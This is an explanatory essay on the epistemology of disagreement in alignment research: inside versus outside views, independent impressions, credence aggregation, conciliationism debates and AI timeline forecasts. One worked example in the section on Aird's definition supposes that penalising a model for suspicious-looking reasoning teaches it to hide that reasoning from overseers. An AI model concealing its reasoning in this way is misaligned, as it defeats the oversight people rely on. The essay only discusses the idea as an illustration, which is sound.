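# Inside views, independent impressions and all-things-considered credences in alignment research

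## What the terms mean and where they came from

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Researchers still disagree about many of its central questions, including how likely advanced systems are to deceive their overseers and which research would prevent it. A researcher may spend months on such a question, reach an answer, and then find that two colleagues whose judgment she trusts as much as her own have reached a different one.

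Many people in the field respond by keeping two answers. One is an *independent impression*, which is what a person concludes from the reasons and evidence she has assessed, leaving out the mere fact that others believe something. The other is an *all-things-considered credence*, which is her final degree of belief after she has also taken into account what others believe and how reliable they are. Psychologists introduced an older pair of terms, *inside view* and *outside view*, to distinguish two methods of forecasting. The two pairs mean different things, but writers on alignment often use one where they mean the other.

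Most of the discussion took place on three websites. Overcoming Bias was, in 2008, a group blog about errors of reasoning, and some of its writers set up the forum LessWrong soon afterwards. The third was the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), which serves a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

### Credence, testimony and deference

A credence is a degree of belief, stated as a probability. Someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 70% thinks rain is a little more than twice as likely as no rain, and should be willing to pay up to about 70 pence for a ticket that pays a pound if it rains. Stating a number is useful mainly because words are vague. Two people may both call an outcome "likely" when one means 55% and the other means 95%.

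The evidence behind a credence can be core evidence, which bears directly on the question, or testimonial evidence, which is the fact that people hold a particular opinion, even if nobody has stated it. Gregory Lewis (2017) gives an example in *In defence of epistemic modesty*. You believe that the bin lorry comes on Thursday, but when you leave for work on Tuesday, all your neighbours have put their bins out. You have spoken to nobody and seen no timetable, but your neighbours evidently believe that collection is on Tuesday, and they are unlikely all to be wrong. Much testimonial evidence now reaches people already aggregated, in forms such as product ratings and opinion polls. Oktar and Lombrozo review the research on what people infer from it in *How aggregated opinions shape beliefs*.

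Deference means adopting a view, or moving towards it, because someone else holds it. If you put your bin out because your neighbours have put theirs out, you defer to them. You can also defer partially, for example by going from being sure that collection day is Thursday to being unsure.

Being persuaded is different from deferring to someone's opinion. If a neighbour hands you the council's letter about the new bin collection days and you read it, the letter changes your mind, and it would have done so even if the neighbour had said he had no idea whether it was current. A rough test for persuasion is whether you would still have changed your mind if the other person had given the same reason but held no opinion. This test is harder to apply to arguments about AI, because the person making the argument is usually clearly convinced of it.

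### Two ways to make a forecast

The terms inside view and outside view go back to a project that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman worked on in Israel in the 1970s. A small team of academics and teachers was writing a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision-making. After about a year, Kahneman asked each member to write on a slip of paper how many months the team still needed to have a complete draft ready for the Ministry of Education. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months.

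Kahneman then asked one member of the team, an expert in curriculum development, how other teams that had tried to build a curriculum where none existed had fared from the same stage onwards. The expert answered, with some discomfort, that about 40% of them had given up. The ones he could recall finishing had taken between seven and ten years. He thought the present team was no better placed than those others and, if anything, slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, by which time hardly anyone wanted the curriculum.

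The expert already knew all this when the slips went round, but he had not connected what he knew about other teams with the question in front of him. Those teams' record lengthened the estimate and also implied a 40% chance of never finishing, an outcome that no one could record on a slip meant only for a number of months.

Kahneman and Dan Lovallo told the story in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) and used it to define the two methods. A forecaster who takes the inside view concentrates on the case at hand, considering the plan and its obstacles, constructing scenarios of how the work will go, and extrapolating current trends. A forecaster who takes the outside view uses the statistics of a reference class, which is a set of cases chosen because they resemble the present one in relevant respects. She ignores the details of the present case and does not try to predict the course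 it will take.

Kahneman and Lovallo's 1993 definition counts extending a project's current trend as part of the *inside* view. People discussing AI quite often call trend extrapolation the outside view, but Kahneman and Lovallo would not have done so unless the trend was compared with a set of similar past cases.

EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view*, an entry in the forum's reference wiki, begins with the original contrast, using the design of a curriculum as its example, and then gives two looser senses. In one, an inside view is whatever a person concludes from their own reasoning alone, while an outside view also takes into account that other reasoners disagree. In the other, the contrast is between the first-person and third-person perspectives, as when the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander asked whether to explain depressed patients' behaviour by brain chemistry or by rational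 choice. Some writers would rather give up the two terms, including the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who drew up lists of what people mean by them.

### Why the two contrasts cross

The looser sense about individual reasoning causes the most trouble in alignment, because it makes "inside view" and "outside view" rough synonyms for "independent impression" and "all-things-considered credence". But inside and outside views differ in how someone makes a forecast, while independent impressions and all-things-considered credences differ in whose judgment she has counted.

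An example from Lewis shows how easily statistics about a group and other people's opinions can be treated as the same kind of evidence. A mother plans to make easy money by day trading, starting with a bet that Google's share price will fall. Her child could point out that she will be betting against hedge funds with better information and more computers, cite research finding that day traders tend not to make much money, or tell her that the whole family thinks this is a terrible idea. Lewis groups all of these appeals under epistemic modesty, the position that one's own judgment deserves no more weight than that of an equally reliable person. He does so because each involves placing the mother in some population and inferring from it how likely she is to be right. But she could look up the figures on day traders and weigh them herself, without learning what anybody thinks of Google, whereas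 the family's opinion is purely testimonial evidence.

In a hypothetical case closer to alignment work, a researcher has to forecast how long her team will need to finish a safety evaluation of a new AI model. She can work from the details of this evaluation or from similar past cases. With either method, she can rely only on her own judgment or also take a colleague's into account.

| | Her own judgment only | A colleague's opinion as well |
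|---|---|---|
| **From the details of the case** | She goes through the remaining tests, adds up the time each should take, and gets three months. | A colleague who went through the same list says five months. She does not know why, but trusts him equally and moves to four. |
| **From similar past cases** | She looks up the company's last ten evaluations and finds that the typical one took eight months. | A colleague who consulted a different set of past projects arrives at twelve. She moves to ten. |

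The eight-month estimate in the lower left-hand cell comes from an outside view in Kahneman and Lovallo's sense. It is also an independent impression, because no one else's opinion went into it. The four-month estimate in the upper right-hand cell relies partly on deference to another person's inside view, but it doesn't use a reference class. Her actual all-things-considered credence would combine everything in the table, so the estimates in the right-hand column are steps toward it.

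In the comments under the forum's copy of Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty*, one reader advised at the time against using the words inside and outside view for this purpose. A person's own credence may rest partly on the reference class she thinks the question falls in, the commenter wrote, and such reasoning involves no deference to anyone. Another commenter reported that people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment organisation in California, mostly contrasted an "inside-view model" with a "belief". The commenter suggested splitting this into three stages: the model itself; a private signal, which allows for the chance that the model is wrong and adds outside-view reasoning; and the belief, which also takes peers' views into account. For the researcher with the evaluation to finish, the model's estimate is three months, her private signal is somewhere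 between three and eight, and she needs to consult others only to form her belief.

### How the independent impression got its name

The second pair of terms has a more casual history than the first. It begins with *Conformity Questions*, an April 2008 post in which Hal Finney, a regular author on Overcoming Bias, defended conformity. The post discussed experiments in which the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after the rest of the group, who were working for him, had unanimously given a plainly wrong answer. Finney thought the subjects should have conformed more, because if eight people tell you that your perceptions are mistaken, he argued, then in most real situations they will be right. Textbooks usually present Asch's results as showing how readily people conform, but Finney saw too little conformity in the same figures. Over 12 such trials, a quarter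 of the subjects never went along with the group, only 5% did so every time, and 32% of all answers were wrong.

A reader named Rolf Nelson replied in *Comment on 'Conformity questions'* (2008), which the EA Forum's wiki entry *Independent impression* quotes, and complained that there was no name for what someone thinks before allowing for anyone else's view. Finney took this up the same day, 12 April, in a second post, *Naming Beliefs*. He said that such opinions are arguably more helpful to know than the adjusted ones, including for people who, like him, lean towards following the majority. His example was guessing how many beans are in a jar. When people call out their guesses one after another, they adjust towards the earlier guesses, perhaps without noticing, and the group's answer is less accurate. Having them write their guesses down instead prevents this adjustment. The nearest existing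 term Finney could think of was devil's advocacy, which he admitted did not capture the idea, and he asked readers for a better one.

According to the EA Forum, the economist Robin Hanson, who had helped to found the blog, proposed the terms "independent belief" and "first impression". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and a co-founder of the organisation that became MIRI, suggested "initial thought", "uncorrected impression" and "independent impression". Anna Salamon and others supported "independent impression", but no clear consensus emerged.

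Salamon returned to the idea in March 2009 in *The ethic of hand-washing and community epistemic practice*, which she wrote for LessWrong with Steve Rayhawk. They wanted habits that would help accurate beliefs spread through a community and keep inaccurate ones contained, even when the people passing them on cannot tell which are which. The analogy is to hand-washing, which protects other people whether or not you know you are infected. Salamon and Rayhawk considered the habit of repeating only what one has personally verified, but thought it would sacrifice a great deal, since anyone can check only a tiny part of what she believes. They found Nelson's separation more promising. If people mark which of their statements are impressions and which are beliefs, a group can still use its members' evidence without counting the same evidence more than once.

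They defined impressions strictly, however, as resting only on evidence "we've ourselves verified", so a researcher's impression would exclude a published experiment she had read about but not checked. Hanson liked the proposal but asked where the cutoff should fall, given that evidence reaches people through many degrees of indirection.

Little happened for some years after that. The revision history of the EA Forum entry mentions one discussion from the period, a 2012 LessWrong post in which Kaj Sotala asked what norms of epistemic hygiene there should be. One suggestion was to separate impressions from beliefs.

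The idea came back in September 2017, when Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, asked in *Impression track records* whether people should keep separate records of how accurate their impressions and their beliefs are. In reply to a question, she explained that an impression is what seems true to you before you take other people's views into account, though another person's view can affect it by changing what seems true to you. A belief is what you would bet on. She imagined a friend's new project that, after a short conversation, seems to her stupid and bound to fail, while several other friends who work on similar projects are excited about it. Her impression is then that the project is unpromising, but her belief may well be that it is promising. To one reader, the word "impression" suggested a gut reaction, but the same reader supposed that Grace meant a considered judgment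 made before allowing for anyone else's opinion, which fits her explanation.

A few weeks later Lewis drew the same distinction, apparently without knowing of the earlier discussion. He separates "credence by my lights" from "credence all things considered". For example, a person might give a claim a probability of 0.8 by her own lights, but have an actual credence of 0.6 after allowing for her peers. Claire Zabel commented on the essay that people she knew already called these impressions and beliefs. Lewis replied that he regretted not having seen the terms and that "impression" worked very well, but he doubted that outsiders would understand "belief" in the intended sense. His objection seems fair, since an impression is a kind of belief in ordinary English, while "all-things-considered" is clumsy but hard to misread.

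### What Aird's definition leaves in

Michael Aird gave the clearest definition in a short September 2021 post, which the EA Forum entry gives as its further reading. Aird defines your independent impression as essentially what you would believe if you weren't updating on peer disagreement, meaning what you know about other people's beliefs and how trustworthy their judgment seems. He adds a qualification that most of the later argument depends on. The impression may take into account other people's *reasons*, so far as you know them, and leaves out only the fact that they hold their beliefs.

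For example, a researcher might give a credence of 30% to the claim that penalising a model for suspicious-looking reasoning will teach it to hide such reasoning. A colleague explains that the penalty falls only on what the overseers can see, so a model can avoid it as effectively by hiding the reasoning as by abandoning it. She checks the argument for holes, finds it rather good and moves to 50%. By Aird's definition, 50% is now her independent impression, although she would never have thought of the argument alone. Then she learns that the colleague's own credence is 90%. He has offered no further argument, but his judgment on such matters has been good in the past, so she moves to 65%. Those last 15 points are deference and count only towards her all-things-considered credence.

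A person's impression can change every time she reads a paper, so "independent" does not mean that she has worked in isolation. Aird's standard is also looser than the one Salamon and Rayhawk set in 2009. They wanted evidence that the person had verified, while Aird asks only that she know the reason. This makes the concept usable in a field where nobody can rerun more than a few of the experiments. It also makes the boundary less clear, because Aird's definition does not specify how well someone must understand a reason before it counts as hers.

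### A worked example

The definitions do not specify how to get from an impression to an all-things-considered credence. Suppose a researcher's impression on some alignment question is 60%, and two colleagues she considers exactly as reliable as herself have impressions of 10% and 20%. She does not know their reasons.

The simplest method is the plain average:

(0.60 + 0.10 + 0.20) / 3 = 0.30

Her all-things-considered credence is then 30%. Lewis recommends this kind of average for equally reliable people. In his example, one person gives 0.8 and the other 0.4, so a bystander who knows nothing else about the question should say 0.6.

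The alternative is to average the odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 60% corresponds to odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. For the colleague at 10% the odds are 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, and for the one at 20% they are 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product:

1.5 × 1/9 × 1/4 = 1/24, and the cube root of 1/24 is about 0.347

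Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability. By this method, her final probability is 0.347/1.347, or about 26%.

The geometric mean is used because evidence multiplies odds. If an observation is three times as probable when a claim is true as when it is false, it triples the odds of the claim. Going from 10% to 1% lowers the odds from 1/9 to 1/99, a factor of 11. Going from 50% to 41% is also a drop of nine percentage points, but it lowers the odds only from 1 to about 0.69, a factor of about 1.4. The geometric mean reflects this difference, whereas the plain average treats the two steps as equal.

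In the example the two results are only four points apart, and few decisions would depend on the difference. The gap is much larger when someone holds an extreme opinion. If the first colleague had said 0.1% instead of 10%, the plain average would fall only from 30% to about 27%, while the geometric mean of the odds would fall to about 7%. If he had said zero, the geometric mean would be zero, whatever the other two thought. This sensitivity is useful if the colleague has seen something close to a disproof, which the plain average would mostly ignore, but it is a fault if he is merely overconfident, because it lets him come close to overruling the other two.

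Equal trust in all three judgments is also an assumption. A researcher who trusted her own judgment as much as the other two combined would give herself half the weight and each colleague a quarter. The weighted average of the probabilities would then be 37.5%, and the weighted geometric mean of the odds would give a probability of 33%.

Under either method her impression is still 60%, because she has found no flaw in her own reasoning. If somebody asks how the question looks to her, she can truthfully say 60%, and a fourth person would need that number to repeat the calculation. The calculation works only if the colleagues' numbers are impressions too. Suppose the colleague at 20% had started at 30% and moved halfway towards the one at 10% before speaking. The three impressions would then average 33%, and the researcher who works out 30% has counted the most sceptical one and a half times.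 She can't tell this from the 20% alone, so she would have to ask him whether it was his impression or already took the other colleague's view into account.

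## The case for giving one's own judgment no special weight

In the worked example, the researcher gave her own impression of 60% as much weight as each colleague's. Lewis thinks people should do this on almost every question, however sure they feel, when the others are their *epistemic peers*, meaning equally likely to be right. He thinks the views of people who are more likely to be right should get more weight than one's own. He intends this as a rule for everyday use as well as a theory.

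### The argument from symmetry

In Lewis's example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees but disagree about whether a particular tree is an oak. They argue until each knows all of the other's reasons, and Adam's credence that it is an oak is still 0.8 while Beatrice's is 0.4. Oliver, a bystander who hears both numbers, says 0.6.

Lewis then argues that Adam should say 0.6 too. Adam knows everything Oliver knows, and the shape of the leaves also strikes him as good evidence for an oak. But Beatrice has considered the leaves too and still doubts it, and they find each other's views equally puzzling. Since they are peers, she is no more likely than he is to be missing something, and the right credence can't depend on which of the two Adam is.

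Lewis argues that Adam can do better by averaging without ignoring what he knows about leaves. Adam's 0.8 already reflects everything he noticed, so if he averages to 0.6 and then moves back up because the leaves look so convincing, he counts the leaves twice.

The Brier score, a common measure of inaccuracy, shows what Oliver gains. It squares the distance between a credence and the truth, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If the tree is an oak, Adam scores 0.04 and Beatrice 0.36, an average of 0.20, while Oliver scores 0.16. If it is not an oak, Adam scores 0.64 and Beatrice 0.16, an average of 0.40, while Oliver scores 0.36. Either way, Oliver's score is 0.04 better than their average. One of them will beat him on any single tree, but over ten thousand such trees he will beat them both, provided they are equally good.

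The advantage grows with the number of people. In Lewis's toy model, guesses scatter around the true value, and the typical error of the average is the typical error of one guess divided by the square root of the number of guesses. Ten people cut the error to about a third, and a hundred cut it to a tenth. The model assumes that people's errors are independent. If the errors of every pair had a correlation of 0.25, the error of the average would never fall below half that of one person, however many people were included. AI researchers read many of the same papers and talk to one another, so the average of a hundred of their guesses may be no more accurate than the average of far fewer independent ones.

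Lewis also concedes that plain averaging is not exactly the right rule, and borrows a counterexample from Hal Finney. Two people want to know whether two hidden coins both landed heads. One learns that the first coin is heads, the other learns that the second is, and each reports a probability of 1/2. The average is 1/2, but either of them would have reported zero after learning of a tail, so both can now be certain that both coins landed heads. Even when two people are treated as equals, the right way to combine their probabilities depends on what each of them could have seen.

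### The consensus Lewis has in mind

Most questions have experts, and Lewis would give their judgment much more weight than an amateur's. He compares the amateur's brain to a sundial and the expert's to an atomic clock. Once you have read the clock, the sundial adds practically no information about the time.

Lewis explains the purpose of this weighting with a story about perfect reasoners who share the correct view on some question. Overnight they lose information, pick up biases and become worse at reasoning, each to a different degree. They wake with different credences, and nobody remembers the original one. If the damage is about equal, their best guess is the middle of the spread. If the less damaged reasoners lean one way, the original view probably lay further in that direction. If one group has a known bias, they can correct for it first. He thinks we should treat existing opinion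 the same way, as evidence of what a perfect reasoner would conclude. A person who relies only on her own view has to hope that her shortcomings happen to cancel out.

Lewis expects modest people to do better in some recognisable situations. For example, a student who has just taken an introductory economics course may think she can prove that a minimum wage must hurt low-paid workers, because employers will dismiss anyone whose work is worth less than the minimum. Economists know this argument and are still divided, so they probably know something else that she doesn't. If she replies that ideology has biased them, Lewis would ask how she is any better, since amateurs also have ideologies and have less training.

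Someone with new evidence is in a stronger position, but Lewis thinks she should believe what she expects the experts to conclude once they have seen it. She can test her forecast by showing them the evidence.

Modest people do worse when a maverick turns out to be right, and Lewis admits that they may be slow to recognise a moral catastrophe such as slavery. But he claims that mavericks are wrong more often. He likens even the best of them to venture capitalists, whose bets succeed more often than chance would predict but still usually fail. This is his impression, and he offers no count of successes and failures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who attacked modesty at length, thinks people can often tell where the experts will go wrong.

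### Beckstead's weaker version

Nick Beckstead (2013), in *Common sense as a prior*, had already proposed a looser rule, that you should believe what you think a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they had your evidence and were trying to be accurate. He calls these people's combined reasoning standards "elite common sense". They should show signs of trustworthiness that many others would accept, such as academic or business success, because the people who most impress you personally are likely to share your blind spots. As a rough guide, he suggests the top tenth of people with an Ivy League education or its equivalent.

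Beckstead treats the coalition's opinion as a *prior*, a credence held before some new evidence comes in. He recommends finding out what the coalition thinks, working out what information and analysis you can add, and then estimating what its members would make of it. You may disagree with their present opinion if you think your evidence would persuade them. This is close to what Lewis says about new evidence, so the two differ less than their slogans suggest. But Lewis defends a general principle about how much each person's judgment should count, while Beckstead offers practical guidelines and accepts limits on where they apply.

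Beckstead also pays more attention to what people conclude than to the reasons they give. In one of his examples, villagers in Java treated children's night blindness by dripping juice from roasted lamb's liver into their eyes. They then fed the children the rest of the liver, which they did not consider part of the treatment. Liver is rich in vitamin A, so the practice worked even though the villagers' explanation was wrong. The example is less encouraging for questions about advanced AI, because the villagers could watch children recover, while nobody has yet seen how most of the disputed scenarios turn out.

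Beckstead tests an unusual view by asking whether you can persuade a broad group of impressive people by rational means. Winning a debate is not enough, because a brilliant creationist could easily defeat a high-school student who believes in evolution, and the student should hardly change his mind. One commenter asked what to do when respected people giggle at a claim and won't consider the reasons for it. Beckstead admits that his approach helps less when people are unwilling to think carefully. He considers it weakest when ignoring common sense could gain you a lot, would risk little, and would soon show whether you were right, as with some start-up ideas and scientific hypotheses. He thinks it may make sense to bet on a few of these without having convinced anyone.

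### Evidence that one's own thinking has gone wrong

Philosophers call views like Lewis's *conciliationism*. A conciliationist holds that when someone equally well placed disagrees with you, you should move towards her view, even if you judged the evidence correctly. Those who hold *steadfast* views think you may often keep most of your original confidence. David Christensen's *Epistemic Modesty Defended* (2013) gives the basic reason for conciliating. People make mistakes in assessing evidence, and disagreement is a sign that you may have made one, which is often a reason to be less confident.

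Christensen's later paper *Thoroughly Modest Believing* (2026) illustrates the idea with a case, credited to the philosopher Adam Elga, in which nobody disagrees. Jocko does a calculation in an experimental chamber and is confident of his answer. He then learns that the oxygen in the chamber is low enough to cause hypoxia, which makes people reason badly while feeling clear-headed. Christensen supposes elsewhere in the paper that hypoxic people get such calculations right about one time in six. If Jocko knows this, his credence in his answer should fall to about 1/6, even if the answer happens to be correct. He can't restore his confidence by redoing the calculation, because hypoxia would impair his reasoning then too.

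*Higher-order evidence* is evidence about how reliable your thinking is, rather than about the question itself. Conciliationists treat disagreement as another example. But in the hypoxia case, the failure rate is known. A researcher who disagrees with a colleague about deceptive AI systems has no such figure for either of them, so she has to judge for herself whether he is her peer.

### Should one be modest about modesty?

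Many good philosophers reject conciliationism, so a conciliationist who follows her own advice should become less confident of it. This is awkward, but it does not show that conciliationism is false, because a person's present evidence can make it irrational to believe something true.

A harder problem appears when she tries to act on her doubts. Christensen imagines Connie, who has a credence of 0.99 in conciliationism, and her peer Steadman, who is equally sure of a steadfast view. After they talk, Connie drops to about 0.5. But she now thinks there is an even chance that she should have stayed at 0.99, so she averages the two recommendations and moves to about 0.75. That makes conciliationism look likelier again, and the same calculation takes her down to about 0.62. If we round her starting credence up to 1, she can stop only at a credence *c* that satisfies

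*c* = 0.5*c* + 1(1 − *c*),

which gives *c* = 2/3. Even this resting place is peculiar, because the likelier she thinks conciliationism is, the more weight she gives to the recommendation to doubt it.

Elga argued in 2010 that conciliationism is inconsistent. Suppose a philosopher meets disagreement about some other thesis and lowers her credence in it from 0.9 to 0.52, as conciliationism requires. She then meets philosophers who reject conciliationism and loses some confidence in that view too. She now has less reason to have moved to 0.52, so it seems she should move part of the way back toward 0.9, but conciliationism still requires her to stay at exactly 0.52.

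Christensen noticed that this argument would also defeat far weaker principles. If you think about a complex issue for ten minutes and then learn that many people, most of them smarter than you, have thought long and hard about it and independently reached the opposite conclusion, surely you should become less confident. But people could unanimously reject any rule that requires this, and Elga's argument would then apply to that rule. Only a rule of never yielding to disagreement escapes, so the argument has probably gone wrong somewhere, although this does not yet show where.

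Elga's own solution was to exempt the rule from itself, so that one should conciliate about almost everything but remain certain about how to respond to disagreement. He did not consider this arbitrary, because he thought any consistent basic method of forming beliefs must be dogmatic about its own correctness. Lewis similarly proposed modesty about everything except the norms of modesty, and admitted that this is inelegant. Christensen objected that people arrive at the exempted rule by ordinary philosophical reasoning, which is as fallible here as elsewhere. To stay certain of the rule, a person following Elga's view would have to assume that she was unusually reliable on this one topic, or unusually lucky, which conciliationists tell other people not to assume.

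In *Six Roles for Inclination*, Zach Barnett rejects the objection that many experts disagree with conciliationism, because he sees it as an argument from popularity. Most philosophers believe that free will is compatible with determinism, but nobody would publish a paper defending that view by pointing out that most philosophers hold it. Barnett thinks the objection to conciliationism is no better as philosophy. He grants that it may still be sound, in that conciliationists may not be entitled to much confidence in their view. But it can't change how the arguments for conciliationism look to someone who considers them directly, which Barnett calls that person's inclination.

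This helps a philosopher who wants to keep defending conciliationism, but it helps Lewis less, because he wants to know what to believe all things considered and thinks expert opinion should largely decide that. Barnett also doesn't try to answer Elga's charge of inconsistency, which requires only a possible situation in which the experts reject conciliationism.

### Christensen's 2026 answer

Christensen now argues that a person can rationally go on believing modestly while doubting that modesty is the correct account of rational belief. His example is Modini, a philosophy student who conciliates. Her credence in her view on a disputed problem in decision theory drops from 0.95 to 0.75 after she sees a survey of experts. She then meets some senior students who hold that rational people trust their own minds and ignore evidence of their own fallibility. Christensen calls this theory Authentic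 Believing and thinks it is false. But Modini has good reason to think the students know more about rationality than she does, so she modestly concludes that they are probably right. She still keeps her credence at 0.75, even though it is irrational by their standard.

Philosophers call this *epistemic akrasia*, which means believing in a way one thinks irrational. The obvious defence is that Modini would rather be accurate than rational, and she expects that ignoring her fallibility would make her beliefs less accurate. Christensen relied on this kind of defence in earlier work but now thinks it fails as a general explanation.

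It fails because philosophers also disagree about what makes a credence accurate. Suppose the senior students persuade another modest beginner, Armod, to measure inaccuracy by plain distance from the truth, without squaring it as the Brier score does. Armod also has a credence of 0.75. By his own lights, the expected inaccuracy of that credence is

0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375.

For the 0.95 that he gave up, it is

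0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.275.

Armod should therefore expect his old, immodest credence to be *more* accurate, and he can't defend 0.75 by appealing to accuracy. (Oliver's advantage over Adam and Beatrice also disappears on this measure, since his distance from the truth is always exactly the average of theirs.)

Christensen concludes that Armod doesn't need the defence. If a die has been rolled many times and landed on two a sixth of the time, a credence of 1/6 that the next roll will be a two is rational whatever theory of accuracy you hold, or if you hold none. Evidence that a belief is irrational usually calls for revision because it is also evidence of a specific fault, such as hypoxia or wishful thinking, and that fault would call for revision anyway. Learning that a credence is not "authentic" reveals no such fault. Christensen compares it to learning that the die is red, which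 has no bearing on how it will land. So modest believers may apply modesty to itself, without Elga's exemption, and remain modest.

This seems to me the best of the replies, though it depends on what the critics of modesty believe.

Authentic Believing is easy to argue against because it has no connection with getting things right. Many steadfast philosophers would say instead that Armod's original evidence still supports 0.95 and that he has now misjudged it. On Christensen's own account, evidence of such a misjudgment often does call for revision.

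### Whose consensus?

Someone who fully accepts modesty still has to decide whom to defer to. Lewis himself raises this difficulty with two examples. In the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would generally have said that explosives many orders of magnitude more powerful were not coming, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said that they were. On the existence of God, most philosophers are atheists, but most philosophers of religion are theists, perhaps because believers are more likely to enter that field. Lewis discounts the specialists for this reason and arrives at a credence of about 0.1 that God exists. Someone who discounted them less would arrive at a higher credence and could claim to be just as modest.

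Forecasts of advanced AI raise the same difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel surveyed in April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. To count as AGI, an AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If the panel does reach that agreement, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with an exceptional forecasting record, expects it in 2047. Because the 2050 date is conditional on that agreement, the experts' figures imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%).

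Leaders of AI companies name much earlier dates, but for different events. In May 2026 the news site The Decoder reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a roughly 60% chance that an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration*, set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, but a target is not a credence. Clark and the Institute's panel could both be right, because a system might design its successor years before it could outperform nearly every lawyer and accountant. Averaging 2028 with 2050 would therefore make no sense. Before combining the forecasts, a modest reader has to estimate the time between the two events, which is itself a disputed question about AI.

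She also has to decide how much weight to give each group's opinion. Like the Manhattan Project physicists, people inside the AI companies have evidence before outsiders do, because they see new systems first. But like the philosophers of religion, they are self-selected, since people who expect AI to transform the world soon are more likely to join an AI company. The companies' leaders also have a financial interest in others expecting the same. Early access is a reason to give insiders' opinions more weight, while self-selection and financial interest are reasons to give them less, and she can't determine from modesty alone how large either correction should be.

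The Institute said in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress. Lewis's damaged reasoners would correct for a known bias before taking an average, so a modest reader should probably expect AGI somewhat earlier than the panel does. But she can't work out the size of the correction from the benchmarks, because experts who were too pessimistic about test scores might still be right that AI will take a long time to get from high scores to outperforming professionals in every occupation. And unless she would have predicted the scores better herself, the panel's mistake gives her no reason to prefer her own unaided forecast.

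Lewis suggests a compromise for such cases, which he owes partly to Eric Drexler. You use your own judgment to work out how the considerations fit together, and defer to others on how much weight each one deserves. Astronomers, for instance, could calculate the acceleration that space travel required, but they were not the experts on whether a rocket could produce it. Someone forecasting AI might likewise ask company researchers what current systems can do and people in other professions what their jobs require. This is sensible advice, but the forecaster still has to rely heavily on her own model of the problem. Lewis acknowledges that the exercise starts to look like an inside view, and that having so many choices to make weakens the case for strong modesty.

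## The case for relying on one's own model

Yudkowsky doesn't think people should always trust their own judgment. He would not try to predict a 5% move in Microsoft's share price, and if he seemed to have found a way to, he would assume he had made a mistake. But he thinks the stock market deserves this deference because of how it works, and that many other bodies of expert opinion do not. He argued this in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a short book he posted chapter by chapter on LessWrong and the EA Forum.

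### Who gains from being right?

Yudkowsky's first chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, uses a joke about two economists. One sees a $20 bill on the street, and the other says it can't be real, because someone would have picked it up already. This reasoning is silly on a quiet street. When Yudkowsky asked twenty young people whether they had ever found a $20 bill on the street, five said yes. But a bill that has lain for hours on the floor of Grand Central Station in New York is probably fake or glued down, because crowds of people have walked past without taking it.

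An amateur who thinks she has found an error in the price of a heavily traded share is almost certainly wrong. Trading firms pay very able people to find such errors, and pay them more when they succeed. These traders soon learn whether they were right. Anyone who notices that a share is too cheap can make money by buying it, which also pushes the price up, and no central authority can stop them.

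In some fields, the people who could correct an error may gain nothing by doing so, while those who would gain can't correct it. The error can then last for years, even if many intelligent people know about it. Yudkowsky therefore recommends asking who could fix a supposed mistake, what they would get for fixing it and how soon they would find out if they were wrong. The answers help you judge how much the experts' disagreement with you should worry you.

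Yudkowsky objects to a general rule of modesty. As he formulates it, you should judge your own reliability by the average for some very broad class, such as people who think they reason well, and ignore anything more specific that you know about yourself. Suppose that a third of all people who believe they are awake are dreaming. By this rule, you should be only about 67% confident that you are awake now. But you have evidence that a dreamer lacks, and Yudkowsky sees no reason to ignore it just because a dreamer might claim to have it too.

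Lewis doesn't have to accept that version of modesty. He gives experts more weight than amateurs and corrects for known biases, so he already uses specific information about who is reliable. He and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about how far people can trust their own judgment of who is reliable. Yudkowsky thinks they should trust it until experience shows that it is poor. Yudkowsky once disagreed with Anna Salamon about how to teach people to abandon projects they have already put a lot into. He wanted to write a detailed lesson for volunteers to deliver, while she wanted to try an improvised session first. The lesson took about two months to write and failed. Salamon had understood his reasons and still thought he was wrong, so he concluded that he was no better than she was at telling which of them was thinking more clearly. He has since been reluctant to disagree with her. Lewis would have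 advised him to treat her as a peer from the start, which would have saved him the two months he spent on the lesson.

### The Bank of Japan

The book's main example began with a footnote in one of Yudkowsky's reports, where he called Japan's monetary policy deranged because the central bank was creating too little money. A friend he calls John asked how he could know this. Macroeconomists have little data and tend to predict badly, and other factors, such as an ageing population and heavy regulation, could also explain a slump in Japan. John had also seen Yudkowsky back contrarian theories that proved badly wrong, including one about the causes of obesity.

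Yudkowsky had taken the criticism from economists who blogged, especially Scott Sumner, after seeing some of them make correct predictions and following their reasoning as well as he could. He then considered the incentives. Only the Bank of Japan could change the country's money supply, and its governors received no bonus if the economy grew. An investor who understood the mistake could not profit by betting against Japanese shares, because their prices already reflected it. The mistake could therefore persist without anyone passing up an easy gain.

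The incentives removed a reason for assuming that the bank must be right, so Yudkowsky could judge the economists' arguments on their merits. The incentives did not show that the bank was wrong, and he says he would not have been surprised to find it competent.

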